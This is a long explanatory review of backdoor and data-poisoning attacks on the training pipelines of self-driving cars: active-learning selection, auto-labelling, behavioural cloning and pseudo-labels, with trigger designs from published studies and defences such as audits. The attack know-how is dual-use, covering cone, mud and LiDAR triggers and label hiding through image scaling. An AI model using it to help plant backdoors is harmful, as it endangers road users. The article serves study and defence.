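Many developers let the network itself help to choose what to label. In this method, active learning, the network processes a large pool of unlabelled recordings and the developer sends the ones it is least certain about to be labelled. The network trains on them, and the process repeats. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

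H(x) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that the network assigns to answer k. If the network gives an image of a traffic light probabilities of 98% red, 1% yellow and 1% green, the entropy is about 0.11. For a second image with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, it is about 1.08, close to the maximum for three answers. Entropy selection would send the second image for labelling and leave the first in the pool.

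*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could exploit this preference. Its attack, ALA, selects images from the class that the attacker wants the network to report, taking those for which the current network's predictions are most uncertain. It adds a wave-like trigger pattern to each image. Then it produces many variants with small changes in noise, blur or brightness, keeps the one with the highest entropy and repeats this up to 15 times. The labels stay correct, so this is clean-label poisoning.

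In the main experiment, the pool consisted of distorted pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker poisoned 0.5% of the pool. In each of ten rounds, the network selected another 1% of the pool for labelling.

| How the developer selects images | Poisoned images selected in first round | Final attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.8% | 16.4% |
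| Entropy, before optimisation | 23.8% | 29.7% |
| Entropy, after 15 rounds of optimisation | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| All poisoned images forced into the first round | 100% | 46.0% |

Entropy selection undid most of the dilution of the poisoned images in the pool. They were only 0.5% of the pool, but after optimisation they made up about 45% of the first batch that the developer labelled and about 4.5% of the newly labelled images over all ten rounds. Zhi and colleagues report that accuracy on clean images barely changed.

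The attack's limits matter just as much for customer fleets. The CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and have one label each, whereas a driving network has to find many objects in a large scene. The pool was also unusually difficult because it included only images that the network had initially got wrong.

The attacker edited files instead of placing an object in front of a camera, and the pattern covered the whole image, which a roadside object would not do. Zhi and colleagues call the pattern imperceptible, but they give its amplitude as 50. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, that is about a fifth of the range, so a person might well notice it. The experiment can't show whether people would, because it used the dataset's existing labels instead of human labellers.

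The attacker also had full access to the network that selected the images. Zhi and colleagues tried the poisoned images on other networks, including some that differed only in their random starting values. The selection rate and the attack success rate fell to about the level of random selection, and standard methods for making attacks transfer between networks didn't help. An attacker on the street has no copy of the network. A car owner might extract one from the car, but if the developer ranked recordings with a different model on its servers, the optimisation would probably be wasted.

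The attacker used the network to find the most uncertain images before adding the pattern, so even the 23.8% before optimisation doesn't show that unusual objects attract selection. Selection alone also didn't ensure that the attack succeeded. With a different trigger, the attack success rate stayed around 10% even when every poisoned image entered training in the first round.

An earlier attack needed less knowledge of the developer's system. Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, studied systems that extract image features with a fixed, publicly available network and train only a small classifier on those features. The attacker knew the public network but not the classifier or the selection rule. The attacker altered 500 images from different classes so that the public network gave nearly the same features for all of them. The classifier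 could not separate these images, so its uncertainty about them stayed high.

On one image collection, the active learner used all 500 of its queries on poisoned images, whereas random selection would have used only 12.6% of them that way. Test accuracy fell from 86% to about 34%. On CIFAR-10, the learner again picked only poisoned images, though random selection would have picked them just 1.3% of the time, so making the poison about ten times rarer in the pool gave no protection. The attack degraded the model generally rather than planting a backdoor, and the effect disappeared when Müller and Böttinger also retrained the public network, which had been kept fixed.

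An equally bad outcome is possible in theory. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022), a mathematical study of learning from corrupted data, considers an attacker who can corrupt a fraction η of a pool of m examples and effectively knows which ones the learner will request. It points out that the first ηm requests could then all return corrupted examples. In a pool of a million recordings with 0.5% corrupted, a developer might label 5,000 corrupted recordings before seeing a clean one. This worst case requires an attacker who can predict the selection almost perfectly.

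### Randomised and mixed selection

Zhi and colleagues suggest making selection less predictable by choosing at random among several rules or combining them, so that an attacker can't optimise images against a single fixed rule. They propose this as a research direction and do not test it as a defence.

The results suggest that combining selection rules would add protection only if the rules differ in substance. The attacker optimised the images for entropy, yet a rule that selects the image with the lowest top probability picked 95.8% of them in the first round. A rule based on the gap between the two highest probabilities picked only 32.4%. Combining entropy with the top-probability rule would therefore add little protection, while combining it with the gap rule might add some.

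Purely random selection would remove the attacker's advantage, but it would find very few rare scenes. If a developer can review 10,000 recordings, an automated search at Waymo's rates would supply about 3,000 genuinely rare scenes, while a random sample would supply about three. Choosing half the recordings by each method would supply about 1,500. If poisoned recordings had made up 45% of the searched batch, they would make up about 22% of the mixed one. Mixing the methods would therefore roughly halve both the poisoned recordings and the rare scenes, leaving the ratio between them almost unchanged.

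A better compromise may be to keep the search but draw at random from a longer list of results. In ALA's setting, a developer could take the most uncertain 10% of the pool and label a random tenth of those images. The list would probably include nearly all the poisoned images, but they would make up about 5% of the labelled batch instead of 45%. This estimate is calculated from the published selection rates, and nobody has tested how well the resulting network would resist the backdoor.

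Random selection can leave out the rarest scenes entirely. If only three recordings show a horse on a motorway and the developer picks one in ten from the list at random, there is a 73% chance that none of the three reaches training. The developer could include every recording of a rare scene, but a recording of an attacker's planted object might then qualify too.

Randomisation helps less against an attacker who puts out an odd object without optimising anything. In the invented example, cutting s from 0.2 to 0.001 would reduce the expected number of poisoned examples from 200 to one. It would also reduce the number of recordings of real roadworks and debris by the same factor, because a rule that selects by rarity cannot distinguish them from recordings of the attacker's object.

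## How recordings are labelled

After selection, each recording needs a label. A carmaker can pay people to draw the label, have a larger model compute it after the drive, or take it from what the driver did at the time. This choice determines whether a scene-only attacker's change to the street can also change the label.

### Human annotators

A careful annotator will correctly label most objects altered to fool the network, such as a stop sign with a sticker on it. To get a false label, the attacker has to fool the annotator too, perhaps with an official-looking fake sign or a lane line painted in the wrong place. Even then, it may be unclear whether the label is false. An annotator who traces the fake line has labelled the paint accurately, and the developer has to decide in its labelling rules whether the network should follow that line.

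People also make many labelling errors when no attacker is involved. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) checked labels that a leading commercial vendor had supplied for Lyft's public self-driving dataset, and found errors in 32 of 46 scenes. They were most concerned about objects that the annotators had missed, such as a truck within 25 metres of the car. In their own organisation's data, both the vendor and an internal audit had missed a nearby motorcycle that was visible for less than a second between other vehicles.

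An attacker might park a van so that pedestrians appear only briefly behind it, hoping that annotators will miss them. Every pedestrian the annotators skip becomes a training example of an empty road. But the attacker can't choose which pedestrians the annotators skip, so the attack is more likely to slightly worsen detection of half-hidden people than to create a backdoor.

Correct labels don't stop an attack like the one in the billboard experiment, because a label gives the answer but not the reason for it. An annotator can narrow down the possible reasons by drawing a box around the traffic light, but the network can still use whatever surrounds the box.

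### Models that label after the drive

A labelling model on the developer's servers has more time and computing power than the network in the car, and it can use the whole recording, including what happened after the frame it is labelling. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2021) describes Waymo's system for LiDAR. A detector finds the objects in each frame, and a tracker links detections of the same object over time. The system then gathers the laser points belonging to that object and fits a better box around them. It merges the points from every frame to fit a single box if the car is parked, and fits a new box in each frame, using the frames before and after, if the car is moving.

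The automatic labels are nearly as accurate as human ones. Three experienced annotators relabelled five recordings, and their labels averaged 86.5 out of 100 on a standard detection score for vehicles, against 85.4 for the automatic labels. The gap was wider when the position and size of the box had to match more closely, with 60.5 for the annotators and 56.9 for the automatic labels.

The labelling model can use later frames to correct errors that last only a moment. *Technically Speaking* (2021), in which the robotaxi developer Motional describes its own system, gives the example of a pedestrian who disappears behind a tree and comes out on the other side. The model can infer that the pedestrian was there all along. Similarly, if a mirror reflects sunlight onto a sign and obscures it from one position, later frames may still show the sign clearly.

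Extra frames help less when an object is misleading from every side. Qi and colleagues report that their system sometimes mistook objects shaped like cars for cars. A car-shaped cardboard sculpture at the kerb might therefore get a "car" label in all 200 frames of a clip, and merging the frames would only make the false box more precise.

Auto-labelling weakens an assumption behind much of the work on clean-label poisoning. Parsons and Li argue that companies labelling their own data keep tight control of it, so a realistic attacker can manipulate scenes but not annotations. But when a model does the labelling, an attacker can change an annotation without editing any files, by planting an object that fools the model. Their experiment doesn't cover this case because they kept the dataset's existing labels.

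Engineers call the labelling model the teacher and the network that learns from its labels the student. Qi and colleagues trained a teacher on human labels for 10% of Waymo's training recordings and had it label the remaining 90%. A student trained on the combined labels scored 70.0, nearly as well as one trained entirely on human labels (71.2) and better than one trained on the 10% alone (64.3).

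But training also rewards the student for matching the teacher's mistakes. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, but if the teacher makes the same mistake whenever a particular object is in view, the student can learn it as a rule. *DetZero* (2023), which describes another auto-labelling system, gives a mild example. The system labelled fewer pedestrians than humans did, leaving out some hard, distant cases, and the researchers expected the student to report fewer false detections as a result. A student could also learn to miss objects that its teacher consistently misses.

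The error becomes harder to notice if the developer also tests the student on automatic labels, because a student that repeats the teacher's mistake is then marked correct. The error can last for several generations if each network helps to build the next teacher. New regions are a particular concern because developers have good reason to use automatic labels there, yet people have checked the fewest labels in those places. When Qi and colleagues' teacher labelled recordings from an unfamiliar setting, the student's score there rose from 59.4 to 64.2.

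### The driver's behaviour as the label

Some networks learn to steer, accelerate and brake directly from camera images. In behavioural cloning, the developer trains the network on images paired with the driver's actions. The actions serve as labels, so nobody has to label the images by hand. Each label correctly records the driver's action but not the reason for it.

A scene-only attacker can exploit that gap by giving drivers a reason to act. For example, they could put an orange barrel just before a deep pothole at several sites. Drivers would brake for the pothole, but the barrel is easier to see in the recordings, so the network may learn to brake for barrels. A person labelling the road surface would not make this connection, but behavioural labels help create it each time a driver sensibly brakes for the pothole.

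Drivers' behaviour helps correct for other tricks. If most drivers ignore a fake speed limit, their recordings are evidence against it. An attacker who drives a participating car can brake for no reason, but other drivers will usually outnumber the attacker unless few cars pass that spot.

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, tested a backdoor of this kind in Car Racing, a simple computer game with five possible actions. An automated player supplied the driving examples. The researchers added a red square, three pixels wide, to 5% of the frames in which the player accelerated (2.31% of the whole dataset), but did not change the recorded actions. The trained network accelerated in 96% of the frames that showed the square, up from 31% without poisoning, while its average game score barely changed (839 against 841).

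The harm the backdoor did depended on when the square appeared. When the researchers showed it at 100 random moments, the average score fell from 833 to 795. When they showed it only when the network's output favoured an action other than accelerating with near certainty, the score fell to about −4,700. They found those moments by reading the network's output at every frame, which a roadside attacker can't do. But an attacker could guess that a sharp bend is a bad place to accelerate and put the square there.

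Kalra and colleagues added the square by editing the image files, and it was always the same size and in the same corner. A real barrel on a street would grow and move across the image as the car approached. Their result shows that recorded actions can carry a backdoor as well as drawn labels can, but they didn't test whether a physical object could introduce one.

### Pseudo-labels

In semi-supervised learning, a developer trains a network on a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled one. The network assigns its own labels, called pseudo-labels, to the unlabelled examples while it is still learning, so a label can change from one training step to the next. In the systems described above, by contrast, a separate teacher produces the labels before the student trains.

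FixMatch, a widely studied method, first shows the network a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled image, for example a flipped one. If q is the network's list of class probabilities for that copy and τ is a chosen threshold, the pseudo-label is

ŷ = argmax q, used only if max q ≥ τ.

The network then trains to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy of the image, such as one with different colours or with part of the picture covered. If τ is 0.95, an image to which the network assigns a 97% probability of being a horse is used in training as a horse, while an image at 60% has no effect for now.

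Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, studied what an attacker could achieve by contributing only unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10, they took 100 images from the class they wanted the network to predict, laid a faint grid over each, and mixed them into the 50,000 training images. With 0.2% of the training images poisoned in this way, the attack succeeded between 84% and 97% of the time against four semi-supervised methods. It succeeded 81.5% of the time against a fifth method with only 50 poisoned images. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than a percentage point in the worst case.

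The paper's summary gives the 0.2% as a share of the unlabelled data, but in the experiments it is a share of the whole training set. On CIFAR-10 the difference is trivial because so few images had labels. The more important discrepancy is in the success rate, which is advertised as over 80% but was only between 50% and 57% for four of the 18 combinations of dataset and method in the main results.

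The poisoned pictures worked because they belonged to the target class. The network first learns what a horse looks like from the clean labelled images, which lets it label the poisoned horses correctly. These confidently labelled "horse" examples all contain the grid, which is easier to learn than the horse. Shejwalkar and colleagues also tried an earlier attack that disguises pictures from other classes as the target. Without access to the labelled data, it succeeded about 1% of the time. The network didn't give those pictures the label the attacker wanted, so the trigger appeared alongside many different labels.

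Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, ran a similar test with FixMatch, using 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images. They poisoned 500 target-class images, or 1% of the training set, by adding a visible pattern to all four corners. With the rest of each image unchanged, the average attack success rate was 73.7%, compared with 32.9% for a network trained in the ordinary way on fixed, correct labels. Moderate distortion made the images harder to recognise and raised the rate to 93.6%. With heavy distortion, the attack failed because the pseudo-labels scattered over many classes.

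During training, the attack success rate stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. Once the network began to rely on the trigger, it assigned the target class to poisoned pictures that it had previously labelled as something else. Those new labels strengthened its reliance on the trigger.

A pseudo-label attack needs a network that is already good enough to label the poisoned examples correctly, so a network may not be most exposed where it performs worst. Shejwalkar and colleagues found lower attack success rates for two CIFAR-10 classes on which the network's accuracy was only 72% and 65%. Very easy classes can also be hard to attack, and Connor and Emanuele suspect that this is why their weaker attacks did poorly on cars and ships. A network may be most exposed on classes of intermediate difficulty, which it usually labels correctly but not easily.

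### From small pictures to driving video

The successful triggers don't look much like roadside objects. Shejwalkar and colleagues' grid covered the whole image. A small pattern of squares had a success rate of only 1% to 15% on CIFAR-10, because the heavy alterations often cropped or covered it. The same would happen to a billboard in one part of the scene, though a developer who used milder alterations would lose some of this protection.

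The grid also depends on fine, repeating detail. Lee, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning*, disturbed that detail in the unlabelled images before training and cut the attack success rate from as much as 99.78% to 0%. A billboard consists mainly of larger shapes, which this treatment is designed to preserve, so we can't learn much about billboards from either the attack or the defence.

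Object detection adds a risk that these experiments leave out. FixMatch skips an image if the predicted label has low confidence. A detector, however, has to label many objects in one scene, and developers commonly train it to treat everything outside the boxes as background. If the labelling model isn't confident enough to draw a box around a pedestrian, the student may learn to treat the pedestrian as background. An attacker would then only have to lower the labelling model's confidence, not make it output a particular wrong label. Qi and colleagues kept every box that scored above 0.1, a low threshold that should reduce omissions but lets in more false boxes. Video can also multiply an error, since a tracker that loses a pedestrian may omit the label from many consecutive frames.

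More recent studies cover parts of this problem. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes clean-label attacks on networks that recognise actions in video. Parsons and Li attacked an object detector, and Kalra and colleagues attacked a driving policy, but both teams used labels that were fixed before training. Neither team tested the case that matters most for customer fleets, in which a model labels video of an object standing in a real street. Such an object could plausibly corrupt the labels, but these experiments don't demonstrate it.

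### What an audit would find

Developers can check a sample of labels before training. Suppose that the 200 planted clips from the earlier example are in a training set of 50,000, and that 60 of them have wrong labels. Reviewers check a random 2% of all clips, or 1,000. Each wrong label has a 98% chance of escaping the check, so the chance that the reviewers see none of the 60 is

0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30.

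On average they see 1.2 of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would have to check about 5% of the set.

These figures overstate how well the audit works, because reviewers miss errors too. If they recognise only three quarters of the wrong labels they check, the chance of finding none rises to 40%. A single wrong label also looks like an ordinary mistake, especially in data as error-prone as Lyft's. Reviewers might become suspicious if they saw three wrong labels near the same kind of object, but the chance of seeing three or more is only 12%.

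Kang and colleagues built a tool called Fixy to point reviewers to likely labelling errors. It runs a detector over recordings that people have already labelled and looks for objects that the detector tracks consistently across several frames but that nobody drew a box around. It then ranks these candidates by how plausible their size and speed are. One 15-second scene contained 24 missed objects, and 18 of them were among the ten highest-ranked candidates for each type of object. On Lyft's data, 69% of the top ten candidates were real errors, compared with 32% to 39% for simpler hand-written rules.

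If a comparison of this kind flags 2,000 of the 50,000 clips and the reviewers use their 1,000 checks on a random half of those, the number of wrong labels they find depends on how many of the 60 the comparison flagged.

| How reviewers choose 1,000 clips | Wrong labels they could see | Average number seen | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 2% of all clips | 60 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Half of flagged clips, 75% of errors flagged | 45 | 22.5 | almost 0 |
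| Half of flagged clips, 5% of errors flagged | 3 | 1.5 | 12.5% |
| Half of flagged clips, no errors flagged | 0 | 0 | 100% |

With 75% flagged, the reviewers would see about 19 times as many wrong labels for the same work and be much more likely to notice the same object recurring. But the 75% comes from a single scene with accidental omissions. A planted object might mislead the detector and the labelling model in the same way, particularly if both learned from the same data, leaving no disagreement to flag. Different sensors help because LiDAR can show that a pedestrian on a poster is flat, even if every camera-based model detects a person. It makes sense to keep some checks random because the comparison can fail completely.

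A person also has to review disagreements between the models. In 2021, Motional described comparing the network in the car with its labelling model and, where they disagreed, training on the labelling model's output because it was much more accurate. This is usually the right choice, but if a planted object had fooled only the labelling model, the developer would be retraining a correct network on the wrong answer.

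None of these checks would flag the other 140 planted clips, because their labels are correct. Fixing the 60 wrong labels could also help an attacker who relies on correct ones. Suppose the attacker put barrels at left-hand bends, and the 60 wrong labels show the lane running straight. Before the audit, 140 of the 200 planted clips pair barrels with a left-bend label. If the reviewers correct every error, all 200 do.

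## What attacks on driving datasets have shown

Researchers have planted backdoors in networks that classify traffic signs, trace lane lines and detect vehicles. In several of the studies below, a real object then triggered the backdoor. The attackers had inserted these objects into the training files themselves, whereas in a customer fleet a car would have to record them. In most cases the attackers also changed the labels.

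### Traffic signs

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) built the stop-sign backdoor described earlier into a classifier for American traffic signs, using stickers such as a yellow Post-it note as the trigger. Accuracy on signs without a sticker fell by less than 1%.

In this scenario, the attacker is the company that trains the network. A customer outsources the training or downloads a finished network, then checks only that it does well on a private set of test images. The network passes because those images contain no stickers. This attacker can add examples with any label, change the training settings or set the network's weights by hand, so a poisoning rate would be a poor measure of how hard the attack is.

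Gu and colleagues explain why one network can have both behaviours by starting with a hypothetical system of two networks. One reads signs, the other looks only for the sticker, and a last step overrides the first network when the second finds the sticker. The customer would notice an added network, but training on poisoned examples can produce the same behaviour in a single network of the ordinary design.

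They then retrained the American network to classify Swedish signs. The retrained network was on average 25% less accurate when the sticker was present. The fault had survived in a weaker form, with the sticker lowering accuracy generally instead of producing one chosen answer. This kind of retraining often keeps the early layers, which detect simple shapes, and some of the network's response to the sticker evidently remained in the layers that were kept. A carmaker that adapts a network to a new country could carry over a fault in the same way, even if all the new data were clean. The sign experiments used images and did not involve a vehicle.

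### Two traffic cones and a false lane line

A lane detector outputs points along each lane line instead of choosing from a list of classes, so an attacker has to specify a false line. Xingshuo Han and colleagues did this in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, which they describe as the first backdoor attack on lane detection.

Their trigger was a pair of traffic cones close together in the next lane, near the line, one upright and the other on its side. They searched common traffic datasets and found no such pair, so the trigger would rarely appear by accident, and there would be no clean examples of it to weaken the attack.

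Han and colleagues assume the attacker is a dishonest data supplier or labelling contractor who can alter a small part of the training set but doesn't know which type of lane detector the developer will train. They used TuSimple, a public highway dataset with 3,626 training images. They pasted traffic cones into between 20 and 100 of these images (0.6% to 2.8%) and redrew the lane boundary so that it led into the lane on the left. Then they trained four types of detector and tested each on 50 images with the cones and the same 50 without.

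They measured the error as an angle:

α = arccos[(g · t) / (|g| |t|)]

Here g is the arrow from the car to the middle of the true lane's far end, and t is the arrow from the car to the middle of the predicted lane's far end. An angle of 0° between them means the car would head in the right direction.

| Lane detector | Unpoisoned, cones present | 20 poisoned images, cones present | 100 poisoned images, cones present |
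|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

The column for unpoisoned networks shows that cones alone do not disrupt lane detection. Without cones, the poisoned networks behaved almost normally, with average errors below 1° for three of the detectors and below 3° for PolyLaneNet.

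Poisoning 20 images produced most of the effect, and poisoning five times as many added only 1° to 5°. Needing so few images favors an attacker, but the training set had only about 3,600. If the attack needs a fixed share of the data, in this case 0.55%, an attacker would have to poison about 55,000 images in a set of 10 million.

### The 96% figure

Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the attack achieves about 96% success with less than 3% poisoned data. This figure is hard to check because their main results are average angles, which don't show how many images produced an error. An average of 24° could mean an error of 24° on every image, or 48° on half of them and none on the rest. A rate of 96% would correspond to 48 of the 50 test images, but they don't explain how they calculated it.

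In an appendix they also calculate a conventional attack success rate, which counts an image if the detector's accuracy drops by more than a set amount. They call the result "very low" and attribute this to the attack moving only the lines of the car's own lane, while the calculation covers every lane line in the image. This is plausible, since the appendix also shows that one poisoned detector still placed about 70% of the lane points correctly with the cones present. The angles are good evidence that the backdoor works, but the 96% shouldn't be compared with success rates from other studies.

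### Labels that become false when the image shrinks

Anyone looking at the images with redrawn lines can see that the labels are wrong. In a second version of the attack, Han and colleagues hid the false labels by exploiting the software that shrinks each photograph to the network's input size.

Suppose photograph A shows a right-hand bend and has a correct label. Photograph B shows a left-hand bend, and the attacker has pasted the cones into it. The attacker changes some pixels in A to make an altered photograph, A′, that minimises

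‖A′ − A‖ + ‖scale(A′) − B‖.

The first term keeps A′ looking like A, and the second makes a shrunken A′ look like a shrunken B. Common shrinking methods use only some of the original pixels, so the attacker can achieve both by hiding B in those pixels. An annotator sees a right-hand bend with a matching label, but the network trains on a left-hand bend with cones that is labelled as a right-hand bend.

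The attacker has to know which method a lane detector uses to shrink images, but few methods are in common use. Han and colleagues examined 21 open-source lane detectors and found that 20 used one of two methods. An attacker could cover both by inserting poisoned images for each.

Each direction of attack used 100 left-hand and 100 right-hand bends. Replacing one photograph in each pair gave a poisoning rate of about 2.8%. When the cones were present, the poisoned detectors were wrong by 21° to 35° on average, compared with at most 4.3° for unpoisoned ones. Without the cones, poisoning barely changed the detectors' performance.

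Han and colleagues call this version "clean-annotation", but the labels match the images only at full size. A reviewer who looked at the shrunken images would see both the cones and the wrong lines. A scene-only attacker couldn't use this method, because they can't control individual pixels in somebody else's camera. Someone who had broken into a car's software or the developer's storage might be able to, but video compression between the car and the server could destroy the hidden picture. The experiments didn't test for this.

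### Real cones and attempted defences

Han and colleagues tested the poisoned networks in a car park and on an ordinary road, using a small unmanned ground vehicle and a Baidu Apollo development car. In one run, the ground vehicle identified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one and drove into the trees beside the road. So a network can learn a trigger from cones pasted into images and then respond to real ones. Han and colleagues show pictures and videos of the results but don't report the number of runs or failures, so it is unclear how reliably this happens.

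They also considered four defences. Neural Cleanse and STRIP both look for suspicious patterns in the classes a network predicts, so neither applies to a lane detector. The third, fine-pruning, removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them, and then briefly retrains the network. The results for the version with redrawn lines, on the SCNN detector, were poor:

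| Neurons removed, of 1,024 | Accuracy without cones | Accuracy with cones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% | 70.5% |
| 250 | 92.5% | 69.5% |
| 400 | 77.7% | 63.4% |

A successful defence would have raised the last column towards 94%. Instead, accuracy fell on both kinds of image.

The fourth defence, median filtering, smooths an image to remove pixels hidden in it to take effect when the image is shrunk. In the example Han and colleagues show, the filtered image still contained the cones. They mention comparing each image before and after shrinking, which seems a more direct check, but left it for future work. None of these tests involved searching the training set for the poisoned images.

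### Mud instead of cones

In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the cone attack is much less effective when the cones' position or the lighting changes, as both do for a moving car. They repeated the attack on TuSimple with a 10% poisoning rate. When the cones in the test images stood where they had stood in training, the LaneATT detector placed 94% of its lane points where the attacker wanted them. That figure dropped to 55% when the cones moved and to 51% in simulated sunlight.

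The BadLANE attack on lane detection uses mud as its trigger, so the trigger has no fixed shape. It scatters 900 brown pixels, about 0.1% of the picture, within a small square at a random place in each poisoned image. It also trains a generator to produce patterns that affect a lane detector the way mud does in sunlight, shadow, rain or snow. The false labels remove the lane lines, straighten them, rotate them, or move them 60 pixels to the side.

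With the sideways shift and a 10% poisoning rate, the average success rate over all these conditions was between 83% and 95% for four detectors. Clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points for one detector and by less than one for the others. Photographs of mud that the network had never trained on also worked.

These success rates may overstate the attacks' effect. Zhang and colleagues measure success as the share of lane points that fall within 20 pixels of the attacker's false line. An older attack, which used a white square in the corner of the image as its trigger, scored about 53% on one detector in every condition, even when the square was where it had been during training. So a trigger with no effect would probably also score about 53%. If so, moving the cones removed almost all of their effect, and BadLANE's 74% on LaneATT at a 1% poisoning rate would be about halfway between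 no effect and a complete one.

The same problem is worse for the straightening attack. Every method scored between 86% and 95%, including the white square, probably because many of the lanes were already nearly straight. Making the lines vanish is a better test, since an attack scores low if the detector still finds the lanes. On that test, BadLANE scored 91% to 97%, while the cones scored only 34% to 47%.

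Zhang and colleagues also tested the backdoor on a JetBot, a small robot that followed a straight lane indoors at 1 km/h. They put A4-sized stickers of mud on the track, or dirtied up to 10% of the camera lens, and ran each condition 20 times. The robot left its lane in 90% to 95% of runs with stickers, 75% to 85% with a dirty lens, and 5% to 10% with neither.

That is a more careful count than Han and colleagues provide for their vehicles, but it doesn't include a comparison with an unpoisoned network driving over the same mud. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that misled lane-keeping systems with dirt patterns and no poisoning, so the backdoor may not account for every failure. The robot also drove indoors at walking pace or slower, so the test didn't cover the traffic or speeds a car would meet.

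Mud is an easy trigger to use, but the attacker gives up control over when it appears, as with a backdoor that responds to any orange barrel.

### Triggers from an image generator

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, made poisoned images that look more natural. Two of the researchers list the Chinese carmaker Changan Automobile among their affiliations, though the experiments used public datasets and public lane detectors. They assume the attacker has the original training set and knows which detector the developer will use.

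The attack, DBALD, first finds the road surface in an image and proposes between 100 and 400 places for the trigger. It then computes how strongly each pixel affects the detector's error:

M(i, j) = Σₖ |∂L/∂xᵢⱼₖ|

Here L is the error, and xᵢⱼₖ is the value of colour channel k at position (i, j). A large M means a small change at that position would alter the error a lot. The attacker picks the place with the highest total, has an image generator paint a patch of mud or a traffic cone there without changing the lane lines or surroundings, and then changes the label.

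With 10% of the data poisoned, the mud trigger's average success rate was 81% to 95% on TuSimple and 66% to 76% on CULane, a larger dataset with busy city streets. On CULane, the poisoned detectors lost 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points of accuracy on clean images. Reducing the poisoning rate from 10% to 1% lowered the sideways-shift attack's success rate on CULane from 74% to 64% for one detector and from 77% to 68% for another.

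It isn't clear which set those rates refer to. Liao and colleagues equate 1% with 177 images, but 1% of the 88,000 images they report for CULane's training set would be 880. They may have trained on a subset of about 17,700 images. An estimate of how many images the attack needs could therefore be wrong by a factor of five.

Choosing the mud's position carefully made less difference than the method suggests. When Liao and colleagues put the mud in random places, the attack still scored 69% on both detectors, only 6 to 7 points lower than with chosen positions. This matters for street attacks, because someone placing a real object can't choose the best position separately for each photograph.

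The dataset and the test conditions can also change which attack looks strongest. When Liao and colleagues ran the older attacks on CULane, the attack using cones as triggers scored higher on average than BadLANE on all four detectors. Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite on TuSimple, where they moved the triggers and varied the weather.

For their physical test, Liao and colleagues photographed real cones at four closed-road sites, by day and at night, and ran a poisoned LaneATT detector on 100 of the photographs. The attack succeeded on 57% of these and on 62% of 50 photographs of real mud. They attribute the lower success rates than in the digital tests to the detector not having been trained on images from these sites.

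Simulated rain, blur and occlusion reduced the rate for cones to between 45% and 49%. The largest drop was about a fifth of the original rate, though Liao and colleagues call the drop slight. They don't report how an unpoisoned detector did on the same photographs, and they didn't use the poisoned one to steer a vehicle.

Further training on clean data weakened both attacks without removing them. After 50 passes through the clean data, success fell by 7 points for BadLANE and from 74% to 64% for DBALD. Pruning reduced DBALD's success to 16%, but only after cutting clean accuracy from 74% to 21%.

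Liao and colleagues also tested three programs that detect generated or edited images. On CULane, each flagged fewer than 3% of DBALD's poisoned images. This result matters only for attacks in which an intruder edits files, because a photograph of a real cone in a street contains no edit to detect.

### Hiding a car from LiDAR

*Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, SenSys 2022) describes the attacker most like a customer in a fleet. In its scenario, a developer collects recordings from the owners of self-driving cars, one of whom is malicious. This owner can't see other people's data or influence the training, but knows the detector's design and can edit recordings before sending them.

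The researchers also give the owner control of the labels, because they assume that car users usually draw the boxes around objects in the data they supply. In the fleets described earlier, the developer's staff or models label the data, so an ordinary customer would lack the control over labels that the basic attack needs.

The attacker wants the detector to miss any car that has a certain object on its roof. They first train a similar detector and use it to find the spot on the roof where the object most changes that detector's internal description of the car. In the training data, they then add the object's laser points at that spot and delete the labeled box around the car, so the target detector learns to ignore cars with this object on top.

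The researchers tested this with the PIXOR detector and 3,187 clean frames from KITTI. Poisoned frames made up 14% of the combined training set, or roughly 520 frames, and two thirds of the cars in each poisoned frame carried the trigger. With a sphere 0.4 metres in radius, the detector missed 92% of the cars that carried one. Putting the sphere at a random place on the roof lowered this to 74%. At a 2% poisoning rate, the attack still hid more than half the cars.

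On frames without the trigger, the detector found about 7 percentage points fewer cars than an unpoisoned one. That loss is larger than most of the lane attacks caused, and a developer comparing the new version with the old one might well notice it. Two other detectors missed 63% and 83% of the cars with the trigger.

A car without a box is easy to spot in a training frame, so the researchers also designed a version that leaves every real car correctly labelled. They generated clusters of points that look like nothing in particular to a person but that the detector represents internally much like cars. They attached the trigger to these fake cars, hid them among similarly dense points and gave them no boxes. In a survey, people recognised the fakes 13.5% of the time. This version succeeded 75% of the time, less often than the basic attack.

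This version is more relevant to customer fleets because human annotators would probably leave the fakes unlabelled too, so the attacker would need to edit recordings but not labels. A labelling model might be harder to exploit because the fakes resemble cars to a detector. The model could draw boxes around them, and the network would then learn that a car with the trigger on top is still a car.

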